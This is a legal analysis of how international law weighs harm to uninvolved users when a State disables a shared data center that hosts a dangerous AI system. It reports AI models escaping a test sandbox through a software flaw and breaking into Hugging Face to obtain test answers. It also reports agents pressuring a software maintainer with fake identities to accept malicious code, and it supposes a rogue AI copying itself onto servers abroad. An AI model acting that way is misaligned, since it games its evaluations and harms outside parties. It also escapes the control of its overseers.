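# Disabling a shared data center: how self-defense, countermeasures, necessity and humanitarian law count harm to uninvolved users

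## Shared data centers, takedowns and the four legal tests

A data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, that houses computers and the power supply, cooling and network links they need to run without a break. Many of the largest belong to cloud companies, which rent out computing to thousands of customers. A hospital's appointment system, a bank's payment records and an artificial intelligence model may all run at the same site. If a foreign government decides that the model is dangerous and disables the site, the hospital and the bank lose their computers too. International law has four separate tests for how much harm of this kind a State may cause. They come from the law of self-defense, the law of countermeasures, the plea of necessity and international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties may fight once an armed conflict exists.

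A takedown is any act that stops all or part of a data center from running. The acting State carries out the takedown, and the host State is the State where the data center is located. Uninvolved users are customers, and people who depend on those customers, who had no part in what prompted the takedown. Some live in third States, which neither posed the threat nor responded to it.

### How customers share a data center

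Everyone at a site depends on the same building, grid connection, backup generators and cooling plant, and usually on the same network lines. Many customers also share servers, the individual computers in the racks. The cloud company uses software to divide one server into several virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer with its own files and programs, so unrelated companies can use the same server. Large AI models are a partial exception because they need so many specialized chips that a developer often rents whole servers, or whole halls of them, though these still depend on the shared power and cooling.

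Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, describe the same arrangement for military customers in *In the Line of Fire*. They wrote it after Iranian drones struck commercial data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 and interrupted banks and payment platforms. The lawyers say that cloud companies may keep military data apart from civilian data by logical controls, such as access permissions and virtual separation, while both rely on the same physical equipment, and that fuller separation may not be feasible for many companies at present. Such a software partition stops one customer from reading another's files but doesn't protect either from a power failure.

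Cloud companies plan for data centers to fail. They group them into regions and divide each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, far enough from the other zones that a single fire or flood should not reach two of them. A customer that keeps a copy of its system in a second zone can switch to it when the first zone stops, which engineers call failover. This works well for customers who have arranged and paid for the copy beforehand, but the copy may be minutes or hours out of date, and the surviving zone needs room for everyone who switches at once. An attacker who disables two zones may prevent failover altogether. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the big cloud companies have contingency plans for natural disasters, but they build their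 data centers as commercial enterprises and do not equip them for military threats.

### Why a State might act against an AI system

Until recently, an AI system attacking outsiders from inside a data center was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had done something close to this during a test of hacking skill (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched program packages for them and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

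A week later the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

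Neither episode comes close to justifying a foreign takedown, because the operators shut the systems down themselves. AISI's staff terminated every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved. The legal problem starts when the harm crosses a border and either the operator cannot or will not shut the system down, or the host State's own government supports the system.

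Rivalry between States is a different motive for disabling a data center. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a State racing to build AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate all other States. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The methods they describe escalate from espionage and covert tampering with a model's training, to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, to missile strikes on data centers, which they think are probably unnecessary. They deny that they advocate attacks and say they are describing incentives that States already have. Because this sabotage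 is preventive, it fits poorly with legal tests that presuppose an attack or an earlier wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that States put large AI data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would not endanger cities. This protects people who would otherwise be nearby, but not a hospital several hundred kilometers away whose records are stored in the building. They also want inspections and other forms of transparency, so that States can tell a destabilizing project from a data center that merely runs consumer AI services. That would help a good deal where the two occupy different sites. Where they share one, the acting State can know exactly which customer it is targeting and still have no way to disable that customer's operations alone.

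### Three methods of takedown

Suspending particular servers, or the virtual machines on them, does the least harm to others. The cloud company can do it with a few commands in its management software and can reverse it quickly, because the files normally survive. A foreign State needs the company's help, an order from the host State, or unauthorized access to that software. It also needs to know which machines to suspend and to account for copies of the model elsewhere. Even this method can hurt uninvolved users. Switching off a physical server stops every virtual machine on it, and if the target is a widely used model, businesses that have built services on it lose those services too.

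Cutting the power to a data center affects all its users. It is also difficult, because data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. The acting State would have to disable those too, or attack the cooling until the machines overheat or shut down. Attacking a nearby power plant, one of the options on the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, could have a particularly bad result, with homes and clinics losing power while the data center's generators kept the AI system running. Cutting the network lines affects much the same users. It prevents the system from acting on the outside world but leaves it running, so it might stop a hacking campaign but would not stop a training run. Operators can usually restore power or connections, but a sudden loss of power may corrupt data being written at the time.

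A State might physically destroy a data center, or part of one, with missiles, drones or explosives if it doubted that a milder method would last. Such an attack endangers staff and destroys the equipment of every customer in the part of the site it hits, along with any data that has no copy elsewhere. Replacing the equipment can take many months. The attack may still fail to eliminate a trained model, because the model is a set of files and someone may have stored a copy in another country.

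The trade-off is legally awkward because the method that spares uninvolved users requires the most knowledge and the deepest access, and a State acting in a hurry may have neither.

### What it means to preclude wrongfulness

A State that disables a data center abroad without permission usually breaches an obligation to the host State, such as the ban on the use of force, respect for its sovereignty or a treaty duty. The standard text on when the law excuses such a breach is the ILC Articles, adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints them with the Commission's commentary. The Articles list six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness": consent, self-defense, countermeasures, force majeure (an irresistible outside event), distress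 and necessity. Each is a defense to a claim that would otherwise succeed, and the State relying on it must justify its conduct.

The commentary calls these circumstances "a shield rather than a sword". They excuse a failure to perform an obligation while they last, but the obligation itself survives. In the leading example, a dispute over dams on the Danube, Hungary abandoned works that it had promised to build under a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia and pleaded necessity. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, adding that even a successful plea would not have ended the treaty and that Hungary's duty to comply would have revived as soon as the necessity ceased. By the same reasoning, a State with a good defense for disabling a data center has to let it run again once the danger is over. That is realistic if the State only suspended the servers, but a missile strike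 may leave nothing to run.

A countermeasure also excuses a breach only toward the State that committed the original wrong. The acting State remains responsible to any other State whose rights it violates. In 2008 the arbitral tribunal in *Corn Products v. Mexico* went further. Mexico had defended a tax as a countermeasure against the United States, and the tribunal held that this defense could not deprive American investors of rights they held in their own name under the North American trade agreement. So a takedown might be excusable toward the host State and still be a wrong against someone else with a stake in the data center.

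The United Nations Charter defines its ban on force to preserve the right of self-defense, so a State that lawfully defends itself does not breach the ban. In the ILC Articles' list of six excuses, self-defense covers other breaches that accompany the use of force, such as breaches of a trade treaty. IHL is not on the list because it imposes obligations rather than excusing breaches. The commentary is explicit that self-defense does not excuse a breach of those obligations.

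### The four tests in brief

Self-defense permits force in response to an armed attack, and a government's legal adviser compares the force used with the force needed to stop the attack.

A countermeasure is a non-forcible breach of an obligation toward a State that has broken international law, meant to bring that State back into compliance. Under Article 51 of the ILC Articles, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury suffered, taking into account the gravity of the original wrong and the rights at stake.

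A State can plead necessity even if no one has acted wrongfully before. Under Article 25, its breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the States owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

IHL forbids attacking a military target if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

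Lawyers use the word "proportionality" for the limits in self-defense, countermeasures and IHL, but each limit compares different things, so a conclusion under one may not hold under another. Calling an operation "proportionate" therefore tells a reader very little unless the adviser names the two things compared. Suppose an AI system in a shared data center has begun to disrupt another State's electricity grid. The damage so far is slight but will soon get much worse, and only cutting power to the whole site would stop it. Setting aside which tests would actually apply, the lack of a gentler method counts heavily in the acting State's favor under self-defense. It counts for much less under countermeasures, because the response is measured against the injury, which so far is slight. It meets the "only way" condition for necessity, but that plea can still fail if the power cut shuts down a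 neighboring country's hospitals. Under IHL, the adviser has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and whether a gentler method is available falls under a separate duty to take precautions.

Courts have not always kept the vocabulary of self-defense separate from that of IHL. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice discussed whether environmental treaties restrict the right of self-defense. It concluded that States must consider the environment when they assess what is "necessary and proportionate in the pursuit of legitimate military objectives", wording that would fit equally well in a discussion of IHL.

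"Necessity" is also ambiguous. It can mean a condition of lawful self-defense, the separate plea in Article 25, or the "military necessity" that underlies many rules of IHL. In the best-known precedent, British forces crossed into the United States in 1837 and destroyed the *Caroline*, a privately owned American vessel that was carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. Lawyers routinely cite the incident as self-defense, but the commentary that the United Nations reprinted treats it as a plea of necessity, from a time when the law on the use of force had a quite different basis.

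## Listing who depends on the data center and what they would lose

All four tests require the acting State to know who a takedown would hurt and how badly. Each test uses different parts of that information, so the legal adviser should collect it before deciding which tests apply, and should keep entries that are irrelevant to one of them. The adviser should make a separate list for each method of takedown, because suspending a few servers would hurt different people than bombing the building.

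### What the inventory records

The harm inventory is a table with seven columns and one row for each user or group of similar users. The example below shows the entries for an imaginary clinic that keeps its patient records at a data center. A foreign State plans to cut the data center's power for two days.

| Column | What the adviser writes down | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality and State | The customer's home State, and the States where its own users live | Host State; some patients live across the border |
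| Service | What stops working | Patient records and prescriptions |
| Kind of loss | Death or injury, physical damage, data loss, outage, money, inconvenience | Outage; possible injury from a late or wrong prescription; overtime pay |
| Duration | Time until the service works again, which may be well after the power returns | Two days, plus perhaps one more to restart |
| Reversibility | What the user can get back afterwards | The records, yes; a missed treatment, perhaps not |
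| Failover | Whether a copy exists elsewhere, whether it works, and whether the law allows its use | A nightly copy at another site, never tested |
| Foreseeability | How likely the loss is, and the evidence for that estimate | Outage almost certain; injury to some patient plausible |

The first column often needs several entries. For example, a payment company may have its headquarters in one State, its servers in a second and its shoppers in a third. Which State bears the harm matters under both countermeasures and necessity, so an adviser who has grouped all foreigners in one row will have to redo the list.

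The list should also keep different kinds of loss separate rather than convert them all into dollars. Only some kinds of harm count under IHL, lawyers disagree about whether an outage without physical damage is one of them, and a single total can't be broken down later. Gross figures for financial losses can also mislead, because a shop that can't take cards on Monday has lost little if its customers come back on Wednesday.

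Foreseeability depends on what the acting State knew, or could have found out, before it acted. The adviser should therefore record the source of each estimate and list unknown users as unknown instead of omitting them.

### Why nobody has the full list

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or say where they keep each client's data. They can also move a customer's work between sites with little interruption, so a list that was right last month may be wrong now. The host State may not be able to help because, according to RUSI, most governments lack a detailed picture of which critical services depend on which cloud infrastructure, or where that infrastructure is.

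The company that runs the site knows more, including who pays for each machine and how large the machines are, but it generally has no reason to look at what customers do with them. Some of its customers also supply others. Aiven, for example, sells databases that run on servers rented from cloud companies such as Amazon. A clinic that keeps its records in one of these databases might appear in Amazon's accounts only as part of Aiven's bill. When Amazon's UAE data centers failed in March 2026, Aiven had to advise its customers to move their work out of the region. *AWS Outage* (2026), a status notice from Red Hat, a software company whose application platform also runs on Amazon's cloud, gave users much the same advice.

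Even the users may not know that they depend on the data center. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that many of the businesses exposed to the Gulf strikes had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and hadn't noticed that their computing went through the region. Abuwasel, a lawyer who practices in the UAE's courts, gives no count of these businesses, so it is hard to tell how common this was.

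An acting State could ask the cloud company for its customer list, or ask the host State's health and banking regulators which data centers their institutions use. In a secret operation, it can't do either without revealing the plan. Its best remaining evidence is what happened when other data centers failed.

### The Gulf strikes of 2026

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has three availability zones in the UAE. According to its public service log, AWS (2026), objects struck a data center in one of them at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1 and started a fire. Firefighters then shut off the power, including the generators. Customers who already ran their systems in more than one zone kept operating.

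About 17 hours later a second zone lost power, and the disruption spread well beyond the machines in those two zones. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone. With two down, customers' attempts to save or retrieve files failed at high rates. The website they used to manage their machines also failed, and nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region. Existing machines in the third zone mostly kept running, but some services there were disrupted because they relied on the other two zones.

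The log shows that the two zones were lost 17 hours apart, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the losses as simultaneous. TeleGeography is right that losing both zones broke customers' standard recovery plans, but the gap matters for the failover column. During those hours, AWS was advising customers to use the region's other zones or another region. Customers who moved to a region outside the Gulf avoided the later damage. Those who moved to the zone that was lost next, or to AWS's other Gulf region in Bahrain, could have lost service twice in two days.

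In Bahrain, a drone came down near an AWS facility and damaged it at about the time the second UAE zone failed. AWS reported structural damage and power loss in both countries, and in some places water damage from putting out fires.

Abuwasel lists outages at three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment platforms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing service Careem. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, notes that the UAE sites were still not working normally on March 11. Whether the strikes were lawful depends partly on whether any military was using these sites, which is not publicly known.

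SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, warns that hospitals without patient records could make fatal medication errors, but it cites no case from the Gulf. It also says the effect on everyday life is hard to assess, partly because much of the available information is written from a commercial perspective. The known harm from the failed services therefore consists of outages, lost data, lost money and inconvenience. The lack of reports of anything worse is weak evidence that nothing worse happened, since a death from delayed care is hard to tell from any other death unless someone investigates it.

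Further Iranian attacks damaged AWS facilities in Bahrain later in March and in April, according to SMEX. The public log is little use for tracking them because AWS stopped posting updates there on March 3 and did not resume until April 30, informing affected customers directly instead. On March 24, W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of a second disruption in Bahrain that month and noted that the log did not list it as a new event.

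AWS's repair estimates grew steadily longer. On March 1, it expected the first UAE zone to recover in "multiple hours", and on March 2 it expected recovery to take at least a day. By April 30, it expected restoring the UAE region to take several months. On September 15, it announced that it could not restore data held only in that first zone, or data held only in Bahrain, where a second zone had failed in April. An adviser who used AWS's own estimate to fill in the duration column on March 1 would have entered far too short a time.

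By then, most customers had restored their systems in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. In its Bahrain announcement, AWS said the damage there exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, so a copy in a second zone is not always enough. Some customers may have had no lawful way to move their data abroad. Abuwasel explains that governments increasingly require public-sector data, and the data of companies that bid for public contracts, to stay within the country, so moving it abroad in an emergency may break the law.

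### A fire in Daejeon and a software fault in Virginia

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses much of the South Korean government's computing. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reports that the fire directly damaged 96 systems. The air conditioning also failed, and staff then switched off every system in the building to prevent further damage, according to The Korea Daily's *Operations remain halted for 647 government systems after data center fire*. Using that article's count of 647 systems, 551, or 85 percent, went down without being damaged by the fire. An adviser assessing an attack with similar effects would miss most of the outage by listing only the equipment hit directly.

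Undamaged systems were also slow to come back. The Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%* reports that 471 systems were still down on October 11, fifteen days after the fire. If the figure of 96 damaged systems was still right, at least 375 of the 471 had not burned. By October 23 the government had 450 systems running, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

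The government also revised its total, from 647 systems at first to 709 by October 11. The State ran the building and owned the systems in it, but still took about two weeks to get the number right. A foreign government assessing a commercial site with hundreds of private customers should expect to do worse.

Most of the reported harm was minor for each person but widespread. The Korea Times (2025) quotes someone who had to postpone a moving contract because the government website that issues residence documents was down, and another who had papers due on Monday. The outage also disabled the national system for reporting infectious diseases until October 28. That could have been dangerous, but officials took the most urgent reports by telephone and had online forms ready for the rest within a day. For the main diseases tracked this way, the forms recorded about 95 percent as many cases as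 the official records later showed. Such workarounds belong in the failover column because they can keep a service running when its computers have no backup.

The Amazon outage of October 2025 happened without any physical damage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to an automated system that manages internet addresses in the company's northern Virginia region. Two copies of a program updated the same record at nearly the same time, which left the address of a widely used database service blank. Other Amazon services that relied on the database then began to fail.

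Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but customers could not reliably start new virtual machines until about 14 hours after the fault began. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the software tried to reconnect with them all at once, and so many attempts piled up that they expired before finishing. AWS had no established procedure for this. Some customers' data-analysis systems took more than 28 hours to recover.

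*AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet-monitoring company ThousandEyes, names Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among those affected. The fault also affected people whose computing ran far from Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some users of Amazon's data-analysis service in every region of the world could not run queries, because the service checked their identities through Virginia. Callers to businesses that used Amazon's call-center software heard busy tones or silence. For nearly three hours, customers could not open a support case with AWS. A list of only the customers whose computing was in the building would have left out most of these people. A State that cut a site's power for a fixed period could not promise that services would return as soon as power was restored.

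### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. The figures represent the harm that the acting State expects when it decides.

A commercial data center in the host State has 20,000 servers and 300 tenants (customers who rent computing there). An AI system that nobody controls is running on 400 of the servers (2 percent). It has already caused a nine-hour regional power failure in the acting State, which killed 4 people and cost $80 million. The tenants include 12 hospitals in the host State and a company that processes 40 percent of the card payments in a neighboring State, which is a third State because it has no part in the dispute.

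The acting State is considering three methods:

| Method | Loss of service | Expected deaths | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the 400 servers | 5 tenants for 6 hours | None | $0.5 million |
| Cut the site's power for 48 hours | All tenants | 2, from delayed care | $120 million |
| Destroy the site with a missile | All tenants, with permanent loss | 8: 6 staff at the site and 2 from delayed care | $900 million |

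The hospitals and the payment company need separate rows in the inventory. The power cut would cause deaths from delayed care in the host State, where the hospitals are. No deaths are expected in the neighboring State, but its shops and shoppers would lose a large share of their card payments for two days. If the adviser recorded only "2 deaths and $120 million", the inventory would not show that the neighboring State would be harmed.

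The missile strike adds the deaths of the six staff and changes the reversibility column for every tenant. The power cut should leave equipment and data in place. Its 48-hour estimate is the most optimistic figure in the table because it assumes services resume as soon as the power returns. In Daejeon, many undamaged systems were still down two weeks after the fire, and in Virginia, some services took many hours to recover after engineers fixed the original fault. An adviser in a real case would want a second estimate for an outage of a week or more, particularly for the hospitals.

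## Deciding which of the tests apply

Which limits apply to a takedown depends on how the acting State would carry it out, what the AI system has done and whether any State answers for that. The adviser can settle this by asking seven questions in order:

1. Has the host State consented, or has the United Nations Security Council authorized the takedown?
2. If not, would the takedown breach any obligation?
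3. Would it be a use of force?
4. If it would be force, has an armed attack occurred?
5. If it would not be force, has the host State committed a wrongful act?
6. If no excuse has been found so far, can the acting State plead necessity?
7. Does an armed conflict exist, or would the takedown start one?

The last question needs an answer in every case, because IHL applies however good the acting State's reasons are. Most of the answers are based on what governments have said rather than what they have done. As Arimatsu and Schmitt noted in *The Plea of Necessity* (2021), no State had yet relied on self-defense in responding to a cyber operation.

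### Consent and the dispute over sovereignty

A host State that consents has no legal claim against the acting State if the acting State stays within what they agreed. In the invented case, consent to suspending the 400 servers would not cover cutting the power to the whole site. The host State also could not waive obligations owed to the neighboring State whose card payments would fail. If nobody controls the AI system, the host State may be in as much danger from it as anyone else, and so may have its own reason to consent.

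The Security Council can authorize a takedown, including a forcible one, without the host State's agreement, but any of its five permanent members can veto the authorization. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, doubts that going to the Council is a realistic response to cyber attacks because they are so fast and unpredictable.

Without consent or authorization, a missile strike clearly breaches an obligation to the host State, but a remote suspension might not. The United Kingdom has questioned whether international law contains any rule of sovereignty that a cyber operation could break. In 2021, Arimatsu and Schmitt knew of no other State that shared this view. However, the States that accept the rule disagree about what breaks it.

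Schmitt and Watts (2016), in *Beyond State-Centrism*, propose that a remote operation violates sovereignty if the equipment then needs repair, including replacing parts or reinstalling the operating system. A suspended server needs neither, since the operator can restart it. Schmitt and Watts would also count unauthorized access followed by altering or destroying data as a violation, especially where this appreciably disrupts commerce. They admit that this view is broad and treat temporary denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable for a while, as an uncertain case.

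If a takedown breaches no international obligation, it is at most retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as expelling diplomats, and the acting State needs no excuse. The limits on countermeasures and necessity then don't protect uninvolved users, because they apply only when the State has a breach to excuse. A government with a narrow idea of sovereignty will count fewer remote operations as breaches, and so faces fewer limits on the harm they do. A cautious adviser will assume that there is a breach, since the host State will almost certainly allege one.

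### When a takedown counts as force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits States from using force against one another. Destroying a data center with missiles, drones or explosives is clearly force, but disabling it by cyber means is harder to classify. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) surveyed national positions and found that every government that had addressed the question looked at the consequences of the operation, not the technology used.

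Many of these governments use the "scale and effects" approach, which the International Court of Justice introduced in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) to decide when an armed attack had occurred. The *Tallinn Manual* then applied it to the use of force. The manual is an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, sponsored by a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia. Schmitt edited it and may overrate its influence, but the survey quotes the governments' own statements at length.

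The African Union's member States say that "scale" includes how long an attack lasts and which targets it hits, and that "effects" refers to the extent of the damage. The adviser asks whether the cyber operation is comparable in both respects to a conventional operation that would count as force. A cyber operation qualifies if it causes substantial physical harm to people or extensive damage to objects. In less obvious cases, governments also consider how quickly and directly the harm follows, how far the operation intrudes into the system, whether a military carried it out and what the target was. Severity is the only factor that can settle the matter alone. Governments choose different factors, so two careful advisers may reach different answers.

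States are most likely to disagree about outages. Several accept that a serious loss of functionality can count as force even without physical damage. The Netherlands, Denmark and Norway also accept that severe economic harm might count, although States have long held that economic sanctions do not. Most cyber sabotage would probably fall below the threshold for force, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, an analysis of sabotage in the race to build AI.

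In the invented case, suspending the 400 servers is very unlikely to count as force, since the expected harm is small and nobody is expected to die. Cutting the site's power is harder to classify, even if the acting State does it entirely by computer, because two people are expected to die from delayed care. The United States refers to operations that "proximately" cause death, which leaves room to argue that deaths from delayed care are too remote. Australia also counts indirect consequences that the acting State should reasonably expect.

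An adviser should assume that the power cut is force, because countermeasures may not involve force and a countermeasures defense would fail if a court later found that the cut did. The cut would be much easier to defend as non-forcible if the building had no hospitals among its customers, so harm to uninvolved users can change which tests apply as well as the result under each.

### When harm counts as an armed attack

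Self-defense requires an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the Court reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, so a State may suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other State that had publicly taken this position on cyber operations.

Governments have given examples of what would be grave enough. New Zealand cites disabling a nuclear reactor's cooling and causing serious damage and loss of life. Singapore cites a sustained, long-term outage of critical infrastructure. France includes considerable economic damage even without physical damage, but says an outage with limited or reversible effects may not qualify.

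On the American view, the power failure in the invented case is probably grave enough to count as an armed attack. On the majority view, it may or may not be, because four people died but the nine-hour failure was not the long-term outage that Singapore describes. More incidents would strengthen the claim, since France, Singapore and NATO accept that smaller attacks by the same attacker, or by attackers acting together, can add up to an armed attack. O'Meara, however, thinks the law on this is not yet clearly established. If several copies of an AI model attacked separately, the adviser would have to decide whether they counted as one attacker.

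A State that acts in self-defense before an attack must still meet the requirement. France accepts self-defense against an imminent attack but not against one that is merely possible, and Brazil and Germany have given similar warnings. Australia interprets imminence more broadly and would let a State act when the attacker is clearly committed to an attack and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. The African Union's members call anticipatory self-defense controversial.

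Even Australia's version would not normally cover the preventive sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

### When no State controls the AI system

If a government's own cyber command runs the AI system, attribution is simple, because Article 4 of the ILC Articles treats the conduct of a State organ as the conduct of the State. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) both conclude that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Autonomy makes it harder to hold an individual responsible, but that is separate from the State's responsibility.

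Under Article 8, a State is also responsible for the conduct of private parties who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it is responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. The standard example is Iran's endorsement of the militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. A host State that publicly endorsed a rogue system's attacks might become responsible for them in the same way.

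Of the July 2026 incidents, one is probably attributable to a State and the other probably is not. AISI is part of the British government, so the United Kingdom would find it hard to disown what AISI's test agents did to outsiders. OpenAI is a private company, so its models' intrusion into Hugging Face would not be the conduct of the United States unless the government had directed or controlled it. Even where conduct is attributable to a State, the State has broken international law only if the conduct also breached one of its international obligations.

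A government system that escapes its operators' control is a harder case. Article 7 makes a State responsible for an organ that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so the government can't avoid responsibility just by showing that nobody ordered the attack. But that rule concerns organs and people acting in an official capacity, and it is unclear how far it extends to software that has copied itself onto rented servers abroad and no longer does anything for the government.

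If a private developer built the system and no State directs or adopts what it does, the adviser normally cannot attribute an attack to any State. Governments disagree about whether that rules out self-defense. Article 51 of the Charter refers to an armed attack but does not specify who must commit it. The United States, Germany, Denmark, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom accept self-defense against non-State actors, as NATO did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Brazil and the African Union's members require an attack attributable to a State. France generally does too, but it invoked self-defense in Syria against the Islamic State group, which it called a "quasi-State". It also concedes that practice may change. The International Court of Justice leaned toward requiring attribution to a State in 2004 and 2005.

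Even the permissive view grew out of cases about people, chiefly terrorist groups. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests that non-State actors "might include AI", but that remark concerns a State's duty to protect people from being killed, not its right to use force. Someone who wanted to extend self-defense to AI could argue that self-defense exists to stop attacks, so it should not matter whether the attacker is human. But it is hard to limit that argument so that it excludes a faulty control program abroad that caused the same nine-hour power failure, which most people would call an accident.

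If a person or company deliberately launched the AI system, the adviser can avoid this problem by treating them as the attacker. If nobody did, the case for self-defense is weak, even for a government that accepts self-defense against non-State actors. O'Meara adds that a State may not use force if it cannot identify the attacker, and that finding the computers involved is not enough. The acting State might therefore fail this requirement even if it knows exactly which 400 servers the AI system occupies.

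### Host States that are unwilling or unable to act

A State that accepts self-defense against non-State actors must still justify using force on the territory of a host State that did not attack it. The United States holds that it may do so if the host State is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. In a 2014 statement quoted by Schmitt and Pakkam, the United States said that the victim State must first make a reasonable, good-faith effort to obtain consent. If the host State is not responsible, the victim State must also take reasonable measures to direct its action only at the non-State actors.

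That last condition can be hard to meet in a shared data center. In the invented case, 98 percent of the servers are doing unrelated work. Suspending the other 2 percent could satisfy the condition, but a missile strike on the whole site probably could not.

France and Brazil reject the doctrine. France says a host State's failure to stop private attackers cannot create an exception to the ban on force. A majority of the *Tallinn Manual* experts supported the doctrine, but O'Meara finds too little State practice behind it and treats it as a proposal rather than existing law. A State that relied on it should expect other governments to call the strike illegal.

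### Failure to stop harm as the host State's own wrong

If the takedown is not a use of force, the acting State may be able to justify it as a countermeasure against an earlier wrongful act by the host State. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, emphasizes that the wrongful act must have actually occurred. A State that wrongly blames the host State for an attack acts at its own risk, and good faith may at most reduce its responsibility. A State also may not take a countermeasure against a wrong it only expects.

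When no State controls the AI system, the host State's most likely wrong is failing to stop it. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a State must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other States. The *Tallinn Manual* interprets this duty, known as due diligence, as requiring all feasible measures against cyber operations that affect other States' rights and cause them serious harm. Germany applies the duty to attacks by private actors as well as by States. Israel denies that customary law contains such a duty for cyber activities, because it sees too little State practice. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that most States with a firm position disagree with Israel.

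Human rights law offers another basis for the duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a State's obligation to protect life extends to an AI system that humans can no longer control, and to threats that cross its borders. It bases the cross-border part on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' reasoning about environmental damage. The argument may persuade a government that rejects due diligence in cyberspace, but it applies that reasoning to AI by analogy. Arimatsu and Schmitt also caution that the human rights duty is distinct from the one in *Corfu Channel*.

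A host State that knows about the AI system and refuses to act breaches its duty of due diligence, assuming that duty exists, but a State that does everything feasible and fails does not, because the duty requires effort rather than success. The "unwilling or unable" test for self-defense can hide this difference because it treats both States alike. A countermeasure is available only against the unwilling State.

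### Why necessity needs no wrongdoer

If nobody controls the AI system and the host State has done its best to stop it, the acting State can still plead necessity. Necessity under Article 25 of the ILC Articles depends on how serious the danger is, not on who caused it. Arimatsu and Schmitt give a similar example in which private hackers operate from a State that is not responsible for them and cannot stop them. The victim State cannot take countermeasures because no State has wronged it, but it may be able to act against the hackers if they gravely threaten one of its essential interests and the plea's other conditions are met. This reasoning does not depend on the hackers being human.

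A State may plead necessity against a danger that falls short of an armed attack, and sometimes before any harm occurs. France has said that it might plead necessity against a serious and imminent cyberattack below that threshold. But the plea strictly limits harm to other States' essential interests, because the States that suffer from the takedown may have done nothing wrong.

The *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed about whether necessity can excuse force. Some held that the Charter allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. They added that force inevitably harms another State's essential interests, which rules out a plea of necessity. The others replied that this could leave a State with no lawful response when an attack is not grave enough for self-defense and the State cannot attribute it to anyone. They also pointed out that some acts of force, such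 as permanently disabling a computer system remotely, neither injure people nor destroy anything.

A further objection is that no plea can excuse breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that States may not depart from it. Arimatsu and Schmitt answer that only the ban on aggression has this status and that not every use of force is aggression. Their view is plausible for a remote takedown that some governments would call force even though it damages nothing. An adviser should not rely on it for a missile strike. The *Caroline* incident is little help because it predates the UN Charter.

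### Whether there is an armed conflict

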